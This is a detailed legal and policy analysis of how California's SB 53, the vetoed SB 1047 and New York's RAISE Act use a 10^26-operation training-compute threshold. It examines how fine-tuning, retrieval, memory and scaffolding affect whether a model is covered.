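# Training-compute definitions of frontier models in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

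## Training compute and the ways a trained model gains capability

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are state laws about the most powerful AI models, which both laws call frontier models. Both define a frontier model as a foundation model whose training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, is more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is one that was trained on a broad data set, produces general output and can adapt to many different tasks. A developer of frontier models must publish a report with each one it releases and notify the state of serious safety incidents. If the developer also had over $500 million in revenue the year before, it must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

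Suppose a company stops training a language model at 6 × 10^25 operations, a little over halfway to the 10^26 threshold. Its engineers then connect the model to a store of technical documents, let it keep notes between sessions, and add software that runs its code, returns the errors and has it try again. The product can now finish jobs that the model alone could not, though the model's weights have not changed. Whether it is now a frontier model, and whether the answer would change if a customer had done the engineering, depends largely on what counts as training and where the model ends and the software around it begins.

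### Counting operations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each one through its parameters. Every parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so running a model costs about 2 × parameters × tokens. Training needs a second pass, backwards through the network, to work out how each parameter should change so that the correct next token becomes more likely. That pass costs about twice as much as the first. Two plus four gives the usual estimate for training:

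training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Both formulas are approximations that omit some computation that grows with the length of the input. For models that send each token through only part of the network, the parameter count should include only the parameters used for each token.

Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, for example, has 405 billion parameters. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, estimates its training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 operations from its parameter count and dataset size. That estimate implies about 15.6 trillion tokens of training text. The same network would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. Once trained, it uses about 8 × 10^11 operations for every token it processes.

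A developer can also calculate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that peak they achieve, and the length of the run. Guidelines that the European Commission (2025) issued under the EU's AI Act, which has its own compute thresholds, cover both methods in an annex. Developers have the figures for either method, but outsiders often have them for neither. In those cases Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when the institute tested it on models with known compute. An error of that size can put a model near the threshold on the wrong side of it. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI gives a figure of 1.5 × 10^26, which it labels speculative, and a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, which includes the 10^26 threshold.

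### What 10^26 operations amounts to

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) converts operations into dollars by dividing the number of operations by what a chip achieves in an hour, then multiplying by the hourly rental price. It assumes Nvidia's H800 chip, with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, running at 15 to 35 percent of that peak and renting for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Under those assumptions, 10^26 operations take between 80 million and 187 million chip-hours and cost roughly $120 million to $560 million. A cluster of 100,000 such chips would take about five to eleven weeks.

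That price covers only the training run. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. A company can therefore spend billions on computing without any single model coming near 10^26 operations, if it spreads the spending across enough projects.

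No known model had reached the 10^26 threshold when officials first wrote it down, but the leading developers have since passed it. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about a fifth of that amount. In Epoch AI's data, xAI's Grok-3 was the first model to pass the threshold, in February 2025, at about 4.6 × 10^26. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected around 30 models above the threshold by the start of 2027, with low and high scenarios of 10 and 80, and over 200 by the start of 2030. Those counts cover only notable models that Epoch AI expects to become publicly known. In its site summary, Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26, and estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

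### Five ways to improve a finished model

Training sets a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Only some later improvements change the weights. The compute figures below all assume a model with 405 billion parameters.

Fine-tuning changes the weights of an already trained model by training it further, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of examples, such as legal contracts or sample conversations. The compute is calculated with the same formula as for the original training, but there are far fewer tokens. Training on a billion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10^21 operations, or about 1/41,000 of the threshold. A less demanding variant freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones beside them. Companies can also fine-tune on a much larger scale. According to the law firm Freshfields, the European Commission presumes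 a significant change when a modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For this model, that would take over five trillion tokens.

Reinforcement learning also changes the weights. The model produces many attempts at a task, a program or a person scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the high-scoring attempts more likely. Each token takes 2 operations per parameter to generate and another 6 if it is used in an update, so a trillion tokens of attempts would use about 3.2 × 10^24 operations, or about 3 percent of the threshold. Because so much of the work is generation, Denain and Wu assume that the chips run further below their peak than in ordinary training, which makes each operation more expensive. It would be odd to leave generation out of the training total, since its only purpose here is to change the weights, though one could argue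 that it isn't training because the same computation is also used to serve customers.

This kind of work also makes it harder to count models. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 by further training its earlier model V3. Epoch AI counts the two as one model but notes that some policy frameworks might count each released variant separately.

Retrieval means fetching documents from an outside store and placing them in the model's input, without changing its weights. A model that finished training in January can answer questions about a report from June because the report's text is in its input. Processing 10,000 tokens of fetched documents takes about 8 × 10^15 operations, or eight seconds on a single H800 at peak speed. Preparing the store for searching also takes computation, usually with a much smaller model and only once per document.

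Memory here means the notes, records or skills that a system saves during use and reads back later. An agent that has worked out how to operate a piece of accounting software can store the steps and skip the trial and error next time. Again, the weights do not change, and a 500-token note takes around 4 × 10^14 operations to write and about as many each time the model reads it. Some systems also use their saved experience to retrain the model, which is fine-tuning even if it is marketed under another name.

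Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it tools, breaks up tasks and runs it in loops. It can be a few dozen lines of code or a large product in which many copies of the model check one another's work. It can use a lot of compute, because the model may run hundreds of times on one job. A job that takes a million tokens uses about 8 × 10^17 operations, so about 120 million such jobs would together pass 10^26, a total that a popular service could plausibly reach. All of this compute goes into running the model, and none of it changes the weights.

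Changing a model therefore takes far more compute than equipping it, at least per use. Yet the two may benefit the customer about equally, or equipping the model may even help more.

### Model and system

In the engineering sense, a model is the trained network, meaning its weights and the code that applies them to an input. A system is everything a person uses, including the model, the document store, the saved notes, the tools and the loop that calls the model. One model can be part of thousands of systems, most of them made by companies that did not help train it.

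President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI (White House, 2023) defined models and systems separately. An AI model was "a component of an information system", while an AI system was "any data system, software, hardware, application, tool, or utility" that operates at least partly using AI. The two state laws define only frontier models and have no separate term for a system. They also blur the distinction a little by beginning their definition of an AI model with "an engineered or machine-based system". A lawyer arguing that the definition covers a document store or a tool loop would probably start with that phrase. The obvious reply is that a foundation model must also be "trained on a broad data set", and only the network is trained, not the document store or the loop.

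### Where the number came from

The 10^26 figure comes from the same executive order, which required companies to report to the federal government on their work with "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these mostly by danger, as models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. Because this definition gave companies no quick way to tell whether they had to report, the order directed the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions. Until the Secretary did so, reporting would apply to any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

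The order also covered computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster at that threshold, running at full theoretical speed, would need about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) records. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* notes that SB 53's threshold is the same as the order's. The federal order had used that threshold as a placeholder, but it is now a permanent part of a state statute.

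A training-compute threshold appeals to lawmakers mainly because it can be applied before a model exists. A company planning a training run has already chosen the size of the network and the amount of data, and can multiply them to estimate the compute before training starts. A test for dangerous capabilities requires an existing model. The federal order accordingly covered planned training as well as training under way, and SB 53 extends to developers that have begun a run and intend to use enough compute to cross the threshold. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* quotes the European Commission's view that training compute is also "reasonably straightforward for providers to estimate". Training compute tracks performance fairly well across models, and a threshold based on it spares small companies, which was one of the California legislature's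 stated aims.

Compute thresholds also have weaknesses. Brookings reports a concern that companies will stop just short of the threshold to avoid the duties. Epoch AI points out that a fixed threshold covers more models every year, so regulators must either cope with the growing number or raise the threshold. The link between training compute and capability also weakens once a model can do better by working longer on each answer. Epoch AI declined to infer training compute from benchmark scores for OpenAI's o1 and o3 because both use extra compute while answering. Retrieval, memory and scaffolding weaken the link further.

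A White House order issued in June 2026 relies on capability tests instead of training compute. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models" using a classified benchmark of their cyber capabilities. Such a test can detect a gain in capability from any source, if the testers run the model with its tools attached. But developers cannot calculate the result in advance.

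### The three state texts

The first of the state texts, California's SB 1047, combined compute and cost thresholds and had a separate category for modified copies of the models it covered. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the 2025 law as a pared-down successor to SB 1047, without the earlier bill's shutdown requirement and compulsory outside audits.

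Newsom signed that successor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. In the bill's findings, the Legislature acknowledges that models behind the frontier may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives these dates and says the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment, published by the New York State Senate as the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the whole December article and replaces it. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that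 the new article closely tracks California's law. Both laws define a frontier model the same way, including the list of later changes whose compute a developer must add to the total.

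## California's vetoed SB 1047 of 2024 and its covered model derivatives

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions of it before the veto. The bill addressed capabilities that a model gains after training by putting modified models in a separate legal category and listing tools, data and outside software as ways to change what a model can do.

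### A forecast before training

The original version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), required a developer to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination" before training a covered model, the bill's term for a model large enough to fall under it. To make one, the developer had to be able to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. A hazardous capability was one that would make certain disasters much easier to cause, such as an attack with a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer also had to leave a margin for safety and allow for "posttraining modifications", which the draft already defined to include access to tools or data and integration into other software.

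A capability counted even if it would appear only after outside experts had fine-tuned or otherwise modified the model to bring it out. A developer therefore couldn't clear a model by showing that it was harmless without modification.

The determination was difficult to make because the model did not exist yet. The draft offered a shortcut for models that would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than an existing model that plainly had no hazardous capabilities. By June the Legislature had made the determination optional and renamed it a "limited duty exemption", but the timing problem remained. A developer without the exemption could still train the model if it took on the full set of safety duties, so the California Chamber of Commerce overstated the problem when it called it a catch-22, arguing that a developer had to make the determination before training a model but could not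 test the model until it was trained.

The first draft also allowed a model to be covered regardless of how much compute was used to train it. A model qualified if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024, or if people could reasonably expect it to perform about as well on common benchmarks as a model that was. On one reading, a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations could have qualified under the second test once added tools brought it level with larger models. The California Legislature narrowed that test in the 8 April version, which required enough training compute that one would expect the model to match a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. That wording still covered gains from more efficient training, but not gains from a search tool added afterwards.

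### Derivatives without duties

The early drafts used the category of "derivative model" mainly to exempt people. The category included modified and unmodified copies of a model and combinations of a model with other software, and excluded only models trained entirely independently. Most of the duties fell on developers of "nonderivative" covered models. Someone who downloaded a covered model and connected it to a document store had no duties, while the original developer had to guard against harm done with the combined system. *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* says that for people who build on Meta's Llama, "the safety question is Meta’s issue and not yours".

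This definition caused problems for both heavily retrained models and unaltered copies. A company could take released weights trained with 10^26 operations, train them with another 10^27, and still have only a derivative, for which the original developer would be responsible. The definition also did not require anyone else to hold the copy. In *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), its analysis for a June hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that a developer could copy its own model unaltered onto different hardware and treat the copy as exempt.

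### From 25 percent to a fixed number

The 5 June version of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), no longer counted a fine-tuned model as a derivative if the fine-tuning used more than 25 percent of the original model's training compute. It also dropped the performance test from the definition of a covered model and added a minimum training cost of $100 million.

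The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, welcomed the 25 percent rule and had suggested something close to it. He reasoned that a company that uses less than a quarter of the original compute has relied on the first developer for most of the work, so the first developer should still bear the consequences. He also noted that the bill required developers to give fine-tuners enough information to work out how much compute the original had taken, because they could not apply the rule without it.

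Combining a model with other software did not affect the calculation, so a model with even elaborate scaffolding would remain a derivative until someone did enough fine-tuning.

The bill was less clear about the status of a model that no longer counted as a derivative. A fine-tuner who added 2.5 × 10^25 operations to a model trained with 10^26 would have used less compute than the threshold. The new model would have been covered only if a court added the two amounts together; otherwise, nobody would have owed duties for it.

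The committee's amendments, in the 20 June version of the bill, settled this by adding fine-tuned models to the definition of a covered model. They also replaced the percentage with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. A model fine-tuned with at least that much compute was a new covered model, and the fine-tuner was responsible for it. If the fine-tuning used less, the model was a "covered model derivative", a new term, and the original developer remained responsible. To close the copying loophole, the committee made developers responsible for both covered models and their derivatives.

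The change made little difference for a model trained with 10^26 operations, since 25 percent of that is 2.5 × 10^25, close to the fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25. The difference was much larger for a model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations, because the percentage rule would have let a fine-tuner use 10^26 operations while the original developer remained responsible. Under the fixed threshold, responsibility would have passed to the fine-tuner at 7.5 percent of the original compute.

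The committee's staff doubted the fine-tuning threshold even as they wrote it into the bill. It required the original developer to guarantee a model's safety through any amount of fine-tuning up to nearly a third of the compute used to train a model at the bill's training-compute threshold, and the staff wrote that "it is not clear that this is possible". They noted that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, according to leaked specifications. By OpenAI's own guidance, fine-tuning begins to change a model's behaviour at 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about one 65-millionth of GPT-4's training data. The amendments did not resolve the problem, but they let a state agency revise the compute thresholds from 2027.

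Summaries from July by the law firms Orrick (2024) and Foley (2024) describe fine-tunes at or above 3 × 10^25 operations as covered models and smaller ones as derivatives, with no minimum cost for either. In August, Wiener accepted another round of amendments. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Nathan Calvin wrote on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explains that anyone who spent less than $10 million on compute to fine-tune a covered model would not count as a developer and would have no obligations. No agency could change the $10 million threshold.

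### The enrolled definitions

Both houses passed the final text at the end of August. Section 22602 of the California Legislature's enrolled bill defines a covered model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, based on average market prices for cloud computing when training began. A model made by fine-tuning a covered model also counts if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost over $10 million.

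Any of the following was a covered model derivative:

1. an unmodified copy of a covered model;
2. a copy with "post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning";
3. a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of over $10 million;
4. a copy combined with other software.

SB 1047 defined fine-tuning as "adjusting the model weights" of a trained covered model or derivative by exposing it to additional data. Post-training modification was a much broader term for changing the model's capabilities "by any means". The bill listed fine-tuning, access to tools or data, the removal of safeguards, and combination with other software as examples.

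Retrieval gives a model access to data, so it falls under the second item in the list. Memory does too, because saved notes are data. If the notes improve what the model can do, the words "by any means" make it hard to argue that they don't count because the model wrote them itself and gained access to nothing new. Scaffolding provides tools and integrates the model into a larger program, and both are on the list of examples. All three also involve ordinary software, such as a search index, a database or a control loop, so a copy with any of them would also qualify under the fourth item.

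The fourth item, a copy combined with other software, did not require a gain in capability. Read literally, it included a covered model behind a plain chat window, so nearly every covered model that reached the public would also have counted as a derivative.

Reinforcement learning probably counts as fine-tuning, since it changes the weights and the scored attempts are probably "additional data" even though the model produced them. If a court disagreed, reinforcement learning would still be another kind of post-training modification, and the copy would be a derivative under the second item instead of the third.

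### What the $10 million clause did

The third item oddly excluded copies fine-tuned with less compute. The bill's main thresholds paired 10^26 operations with $100 million, or one dollar for every 10^18 operations. At that price, fine-tuning with fewer than 10^25 operations would cost less than $10 million, too little for the copy to count. The item therefore covered only copies fine-tuned with between 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 operations.

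Almost all fine-tuning costs less than the $10 million floor. At the same price, fine-tuning a 405-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens costs around $2,400, and the 200,000 tokens in the committee's example would cost about fifty cents. A company would need about four trillion tokens to reach the floor.

The gap also depended on the market price of compute. Mowshowitz reported a rough calculation by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that put the price of 10^26 operations at $70 million in early 2024, and he expected the price to fall. Denain and Wu's highest estimate is $560 million.

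| Market price of 10^26 operations | Operations that $10 million buys | Fine-tunes under the third item |
|---|---|---|
| $560 million | 1.8 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 |
| $100 million | 10^25 | 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 |
| $70 million | 1.4 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 |
| $33 million | 3 × 10^25 | none |

If the price of 10^26 operations fell below about $33 million, a second gap would open. Some fine-tunes would use more than 3 × 10^25 operations but cost less than $10 million, so they would be neither covered models nor derivatives under the third item. Cheaper computing would also raise the amount of compute needed to meet the main threshold. At $70 million for 10^26 operations, a model would have to use about 1.4 × 10^26 before its cost passed $100 million.

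The gap for small fine-tunes looks like a drafting accident. In the definition of a covered model, the $10 million floor protects fine-tuners, because a company that spends less does not become a developer. The drafters seem to have put the same words into the definition of a derivative, where they instead remove small fine-tunes from what the original developer must answer for.

Readers at the time disagreed about what the clause meant. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes a derivative as a copy or modified version of a covered model, with no minimum cost. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, wrote that a fine-tune had to reach 3 × 10^25 operations to become non-derivative, which implies that any fine-tune below that threshold was a derivative. Inside Global Tech, a blog of the law firm Covington, described 3 × 10^25 operations as the minimum for a fine-tuned derivative, although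 the bill set that figure as a maximum.

It is debatable whether another item fills the gap. The second cannot, because it expressly excludes fine-tuning. The fourth probably can, because a copy fine-tuned for $2,400 is still a copy of a covered model, and running it in an application combines it with other software. The bill's instruction to courts to construe it liberally supports this reading. However, if the fourth item covers every fine-tuned copy in use, the $10 million floor in the third has almost no effect, and courts usually avoid readings that make a clause pointless. A compromise would be to treat the combined product as covered because of the added software, but not hold the developer responsible for the fine-tuning itself. That is hard to apply when the fine-tuning made the product dangerous.

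In practice the gap might have mattered less than it seems. The definition of post-training modification had no minimum cost, and the developer's testing had to cover the risks of such modifications. The ban on releasing dangerous models also applied if the covered model itself would "materially enable" a disaster. A developer that released weights anyone could make dangerous for fifty cents could hardly defend itself by arguing that the modified copy wasn't a derivative under the bill, because it had still released the covered model that made the harm possible.

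### When a fine-tuner became a developer

SB 1047 defined a developer as the person who performed the "initial training" of a covered model, either by training one from scratch or by fine-tuning an existing covered model or derivative beyond thresholds of 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, the compute threshold was harder to reach, because 3 × 10^25 operations would cost $30 million. A company that spent $20 million on fine-tuning would pass the cost threshold but not the compute threshold, so its product would remain a derivative of someone else's model. Fine-tuning a 405-billion-parameter model past both thresholds would take about 12 trillion tokens, which is close to training a large model from scratch.

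A company might download a model that others had already fine-tuned extensively, without knowing how much compute they had used. Calvin explained that the August amendments made each person responsible only for their own fine-tuning, which had to meet the full threshold on its own. He expected ordinary legal doctrines to deal with companies that deliberately split up a run.

No amount of work on retrieval, memory or scaffolding would have made a company a developer under SB 1047. If a company had spent $50 million on software that made a covered model far better at programming or chemistry, it would have owed none of a developer's duties, because it had not adjusted the model's weights. Its product would have been a covered model derivative, but the duties for derivatives belonged to whoever had trained the model.

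### Duties for copies in other hands

Some of those duties, in section 22603, applied to derivatives whether or not the developer controlled them. Before training, the developer had to write a safety protocol with a testing procedure for both the covered model and its derivatives. The protocol had to describe how the tests assessed the risks of post-training modifications, including the possibility that someone could use the model itself to make them. Before release, the developer had to take reasonable care to implement safeguards that would prevent the model and its derivatives from causing or materially enabling a critical harm. Critical harms were mass casualties from weapons of mass destruction, mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks or autonomous AI conduct, and anything of comparable severity. The developer also had to take reasonable care to make such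 harms traceable to the model.

The bill's widest-reaching provision would have barred a developer from using a covered model or derivative, or making one available, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. A developer could therefore have been barred from releasing its own model because of what another company might later build from it.

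Other duties covered only derivatives "controlled by the developer". The developer had to protect them against theft and unsafe modification, be able to shut them all down, and report safety incidents that affected them to the Attorney General within 72 hours. These tasks require access to the machine where the model is running, which a developer doesn't have when someone else runs a copy on their own server.

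The bill did not define control. If a developer adds a code-running tool and long-term memory to its own product, the product is a derivative under its control and all the duties apply. If someone else downloads the weights and adds the same tools, the developer must still meet the testing and safeguard duties, but not the shutdown or incident-reporting duties. In the most common case, which falls between these two, a customer builds an application that sends requests to a model on the developer's servers. The best reading is probably that the developer controls the copy of the model but not the customer's software, and must be able to shut down that copy and report incidents involving it.

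The bill required a developer to send the Attorney General a signed compliance statement within 30 days of first using or releasing a covered model, but not to file another for a derivative if it had already filed one for the parent. The developer also had to review its safety protocol every year to account for changes in the model's capabilities. It could therefore add powerful scaffolding in February and update its written procedures much later in the year. In the meantime, it still had to take reasonable care and could not use the model if doing so posed an unreasonable risk.

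The bill voided contract terms that shifted liability for a violation onto customers in exchange for access to the developer's products. It excluded from "critical harm" any harm from a model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute" to that software's ability to do the harm. For example, if a criminal connected a covered model to a hacking program that worked just as well with a much weaker model, or with none, the combination would still be a derivative, but the resulting damage would not be a critical harm.

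### Only descendants of a covered model

All four kinds of derivative started from a covered model. The bill also defined post-training modification as a change to a covered model or one of its derivatives. A model that had never crossed the thresholds therefore could not have derivatives under the bill, no matter what anyone added to it.

SB 1047 would therefore not have applied to the company with a model trained at 6 × 10^25 operations, even if retrieval, memory and scaffolding had made its product better than every covered model on the market. If the company had started from a model trained at 1.1 × 10^26 operations for $110 million, the same additions would have produced a derivative with a full set of duties. The limit excluded every model in use in 2024. The Assembly committee noted that the most advanced models at the time had used about a tenth of the bill's compute threshold.

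Further training of a smaller model is more debatable. Suppose the company trains its 6 × 10^25-operation model for another 5 × 10^25 operations. This does not meet the bill's definition of fine-tuning, because the starting point is not a covered model. The extra work is arguably just more training, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26 operations and makes the model covered if the combined cost is over $100 million. A counterargument is that the bill measured cost at prices "at the start of training", which suggests a single run. SB 53 expressly resolves this question for a developer's own later training.

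### The open-weight objection

SB 1047's rules about other people's modifications would have most affected open-weight developers, who publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Meta could train a model to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks, but someone who downloaded the weights could fine-tune the refusals away. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* concluded that Meta might be able to comply only by not releasing the weights.

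House Science Committee Democrats objected on economic grounds in a letter to Wiener. They argued that small companies can use advanced models because large companies make them available, and that large companies would stop if they became liable for downstream misuse. They also warned that no entrepreneur would build on a model that its developer could switch off at any time. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) supported the bill's aims in their own letter but wanted changes to protect open-source work. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that liability should fall on the user who intended the harm. Tech Policy Press' *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* argued that the problem would grow as larger training budgets brought harmless models above the thresholds and the bill demanded "the impossible" of anyone who wanted to release them openly.

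Wiener maintained that the bill "does nothing to stifle the power of open-source". The sponsors could most easily answer the complaint about shutdown. The 5 June version exempted models that people had obtained under a standard, non-negotiated licence, and the committee's amendments two weeks later limited shutdown to derivatives under the developer's control. In its analysis, the committee assured open-source users that the models they downloaded would contain no "immutable kill switch". Mowshowitz thought the bill had meant this from the start, and he considered it a real weakness because nobody can recall an open model that turns out to be dangerous.

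The August amendments went further, relieving fine-tuners who spent less than $10 million of any duties. The drafters replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law, so that a developer did not have to promise a result. They also excluded harm that the developer's work had neither caused nor materially enabled. In Calvin's example, the original developer would not be liable if a criminal modified a safe model into a dangerous one but could just as easily have built the dangerous one from scratch.

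The critics' remaining objection, to the bar on release, had some merit. The Legislature's own staff had described how little fine-tuning it takes to change a model's behaviour, so a developer could not plausibly claim that it had failed to foresee the removal of safeguards. If only refusal training prevented a model from helping someone build a biological weapon, that training would have counted for very little in deciding whether to publish the weights. But the bill would still have allowed a developer to publish a model that could not materially help with a critical harm, even after expert fine-tuning and with good tools.

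The dispute was mainly about who should bear the risk of a model that is safe as released but dangerous after a cheap modification. Understanding AI reported that some of the bill's supporters accepted that it might stop such releases and thought it should. Mowshowitz argued that anyone who wants responsibility to end at the first modification is in effect asking for no rules on open models. The critics' strongest reply is that a developer can test only for the modifications it can think of, while the public will have the weights for years. The bill's reasonable-care standard partly answers this objection because it did not require a developer to foresee everything, but no court ever had to decide how much foresight it did require.

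The penalties were modest for companies of this size. The Attorney General could seek a civil penalty only if a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety. The maximum was 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation, or about $10 million for a model just over the cost threshold, and 30 percent for later violations. But courts could also award damages, which would probably be far larger for a disaster that killed many people.

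### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote that the central question was whether to regulate models by the cost and number of computations needed to develop them, or by their actual risks. He argued that focusing only on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so.

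Newsom also thought the bill too strict with large models. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) quotes his objection that it ignored whether a system worked in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. This is partly fair, because the protocols, audits and annual statements applied to every covered model in commercial or public use, even one that only sorted invoices. But the bar on release concerned only disasters, so such a model was unlikely to breach it.

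The criticism about smaller models was stronger, and it applied to derivatives as well. A small model with good tools fell outside the bill because it was not derived from a covered model. The Assembly committee had conceded in June that a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be capable of causing a critical harm. Its remedy, the power to revise the compute thresholds, would not have gone far enough. From 2027, the Government Operations Agency could have lowered the number of operations but not the $100 million minimum cost, so models that cost less than that to train would have stayed outside the bill however capable they became.

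Newsom was open to state regulation in principle. Legal Dive quotes him as saying that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if it was based on "empirical evidence and science". Wiener responded that the veto meant companies building a powerful technology faced no binding restrictions from American policymakers. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, has no minimum training cost.

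## SB 53 of 2025: what counts when a developer changes its own model

SB 53 sets a threshold of 10^26 operations and specifies which operations count toward it. Unlike SB 1047, which had a list of derivatives, it has no category for modified copies. When a developer improves its own finished model, the model's legal status depends on how much computing the improvement took and whether that computing counts toward the total.

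### From the working group to the final text

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts to advise the state on frontier models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley led the group, which published its final report on 17 June 2025.

The group considered thresholds useful but advised against relying on training compute alone, because it is a poor guide to how people will use a model and developers had begun to shift computing from training models to running them. The group thought compute might work best as a first filter. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, quotes the group's advice that lawmakers should be able both to update the numbers and "to change the metrics altogether".

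Arnold and Bernardo (2025) gave a stronger defence of training compute in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, comments they sent to the group in April. They conceded that models do better when they can compute for longer on each answer, but said that when two models get the same amount of computing per answer, the one with more training compute still tends to perform better. They nevertheless expected any fixed threshold to become obsolete, partly because of distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. They recommended pairing compute with capability tests, but the Legislature did not adopt that recommendation.

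Until July 2025, SB 53 dealt with a public computing cluster and whistleblower protection. Senator Scott Wiener then added safety disclosures for the largest AI companies, which he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. In that draft, the compute threshold determined which companies the bill covered, not which models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's earlier analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) and written for a hearing on 16 July, defines a "large developer" as anyone who had trained, or begun to train, at least one foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. A large developer had duties for its foundation models generally, including the small ones. It could leave a model out of its safety protocol if the model posed no material catastrophic risk, but it had to explain how it decided this.

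Before the September amendments, a company with one very large model could not have ignored a smaller one that it had made dangerous by adding tools. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the amendments excluded foundation models that do not meet the compute threshold and removed the Attorney General's power to revise the bill's scope by regulation. The Department of Technology will instead recommend changes to the Legislature each year.

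Wiener told the September hearing that the bill's requirements now applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which he called consistent with SB 1047. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), he mentioned one exception, the whistleblower protections, which also cover smaller models. The full act, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk separately for those protections, and that definition refers to any foundation model. A safety employee at a frontier developer can therefore be legally protected when reporting that tools have made a smaller model dangerous, even though the company doesn't have to disclose anything about that model.

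According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), lawmakers last amended the bill on 5 September. The Assembly passed it 59 to 7 a week later, and the Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes 29 to 8 on 13 September.

### Definitions without a test of skill

The act defines a frontier model as a kind of foundation model, which it defines as a kind of artificial intelligence model.

SB 53 defines an artificial intelligence model as an "engineered or machine-based system" that varies in autonomy and can infer from its input how to generate outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments". Much of this definition is too broad to exclude anything. It sets no minimum level of autonomy, so a developer does not change a model's status by putting it in a loop that lets it work alone for hours. Both a command that runs a program and an ordinary email influence a virtual environment.

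The definition's reference to input is more useful. A language model receives a fetched document or saved note as part of its input, which suggests that the document store is outside the model. But if "system" means the whole product, the input is the customer's question, and fetching the document is part of how the system produces an answer. The definition alone does not settle which reading is right.

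A foundation model must also have broad training data, general output and adaptability, but none of these conditions sets a standard of performance. Adaptability comes closest, but it concerns the range of tasks a model can do, not how well it does them. The conditions therefore cover a mediocre general chatbot but exclude a chess program that beats every human.

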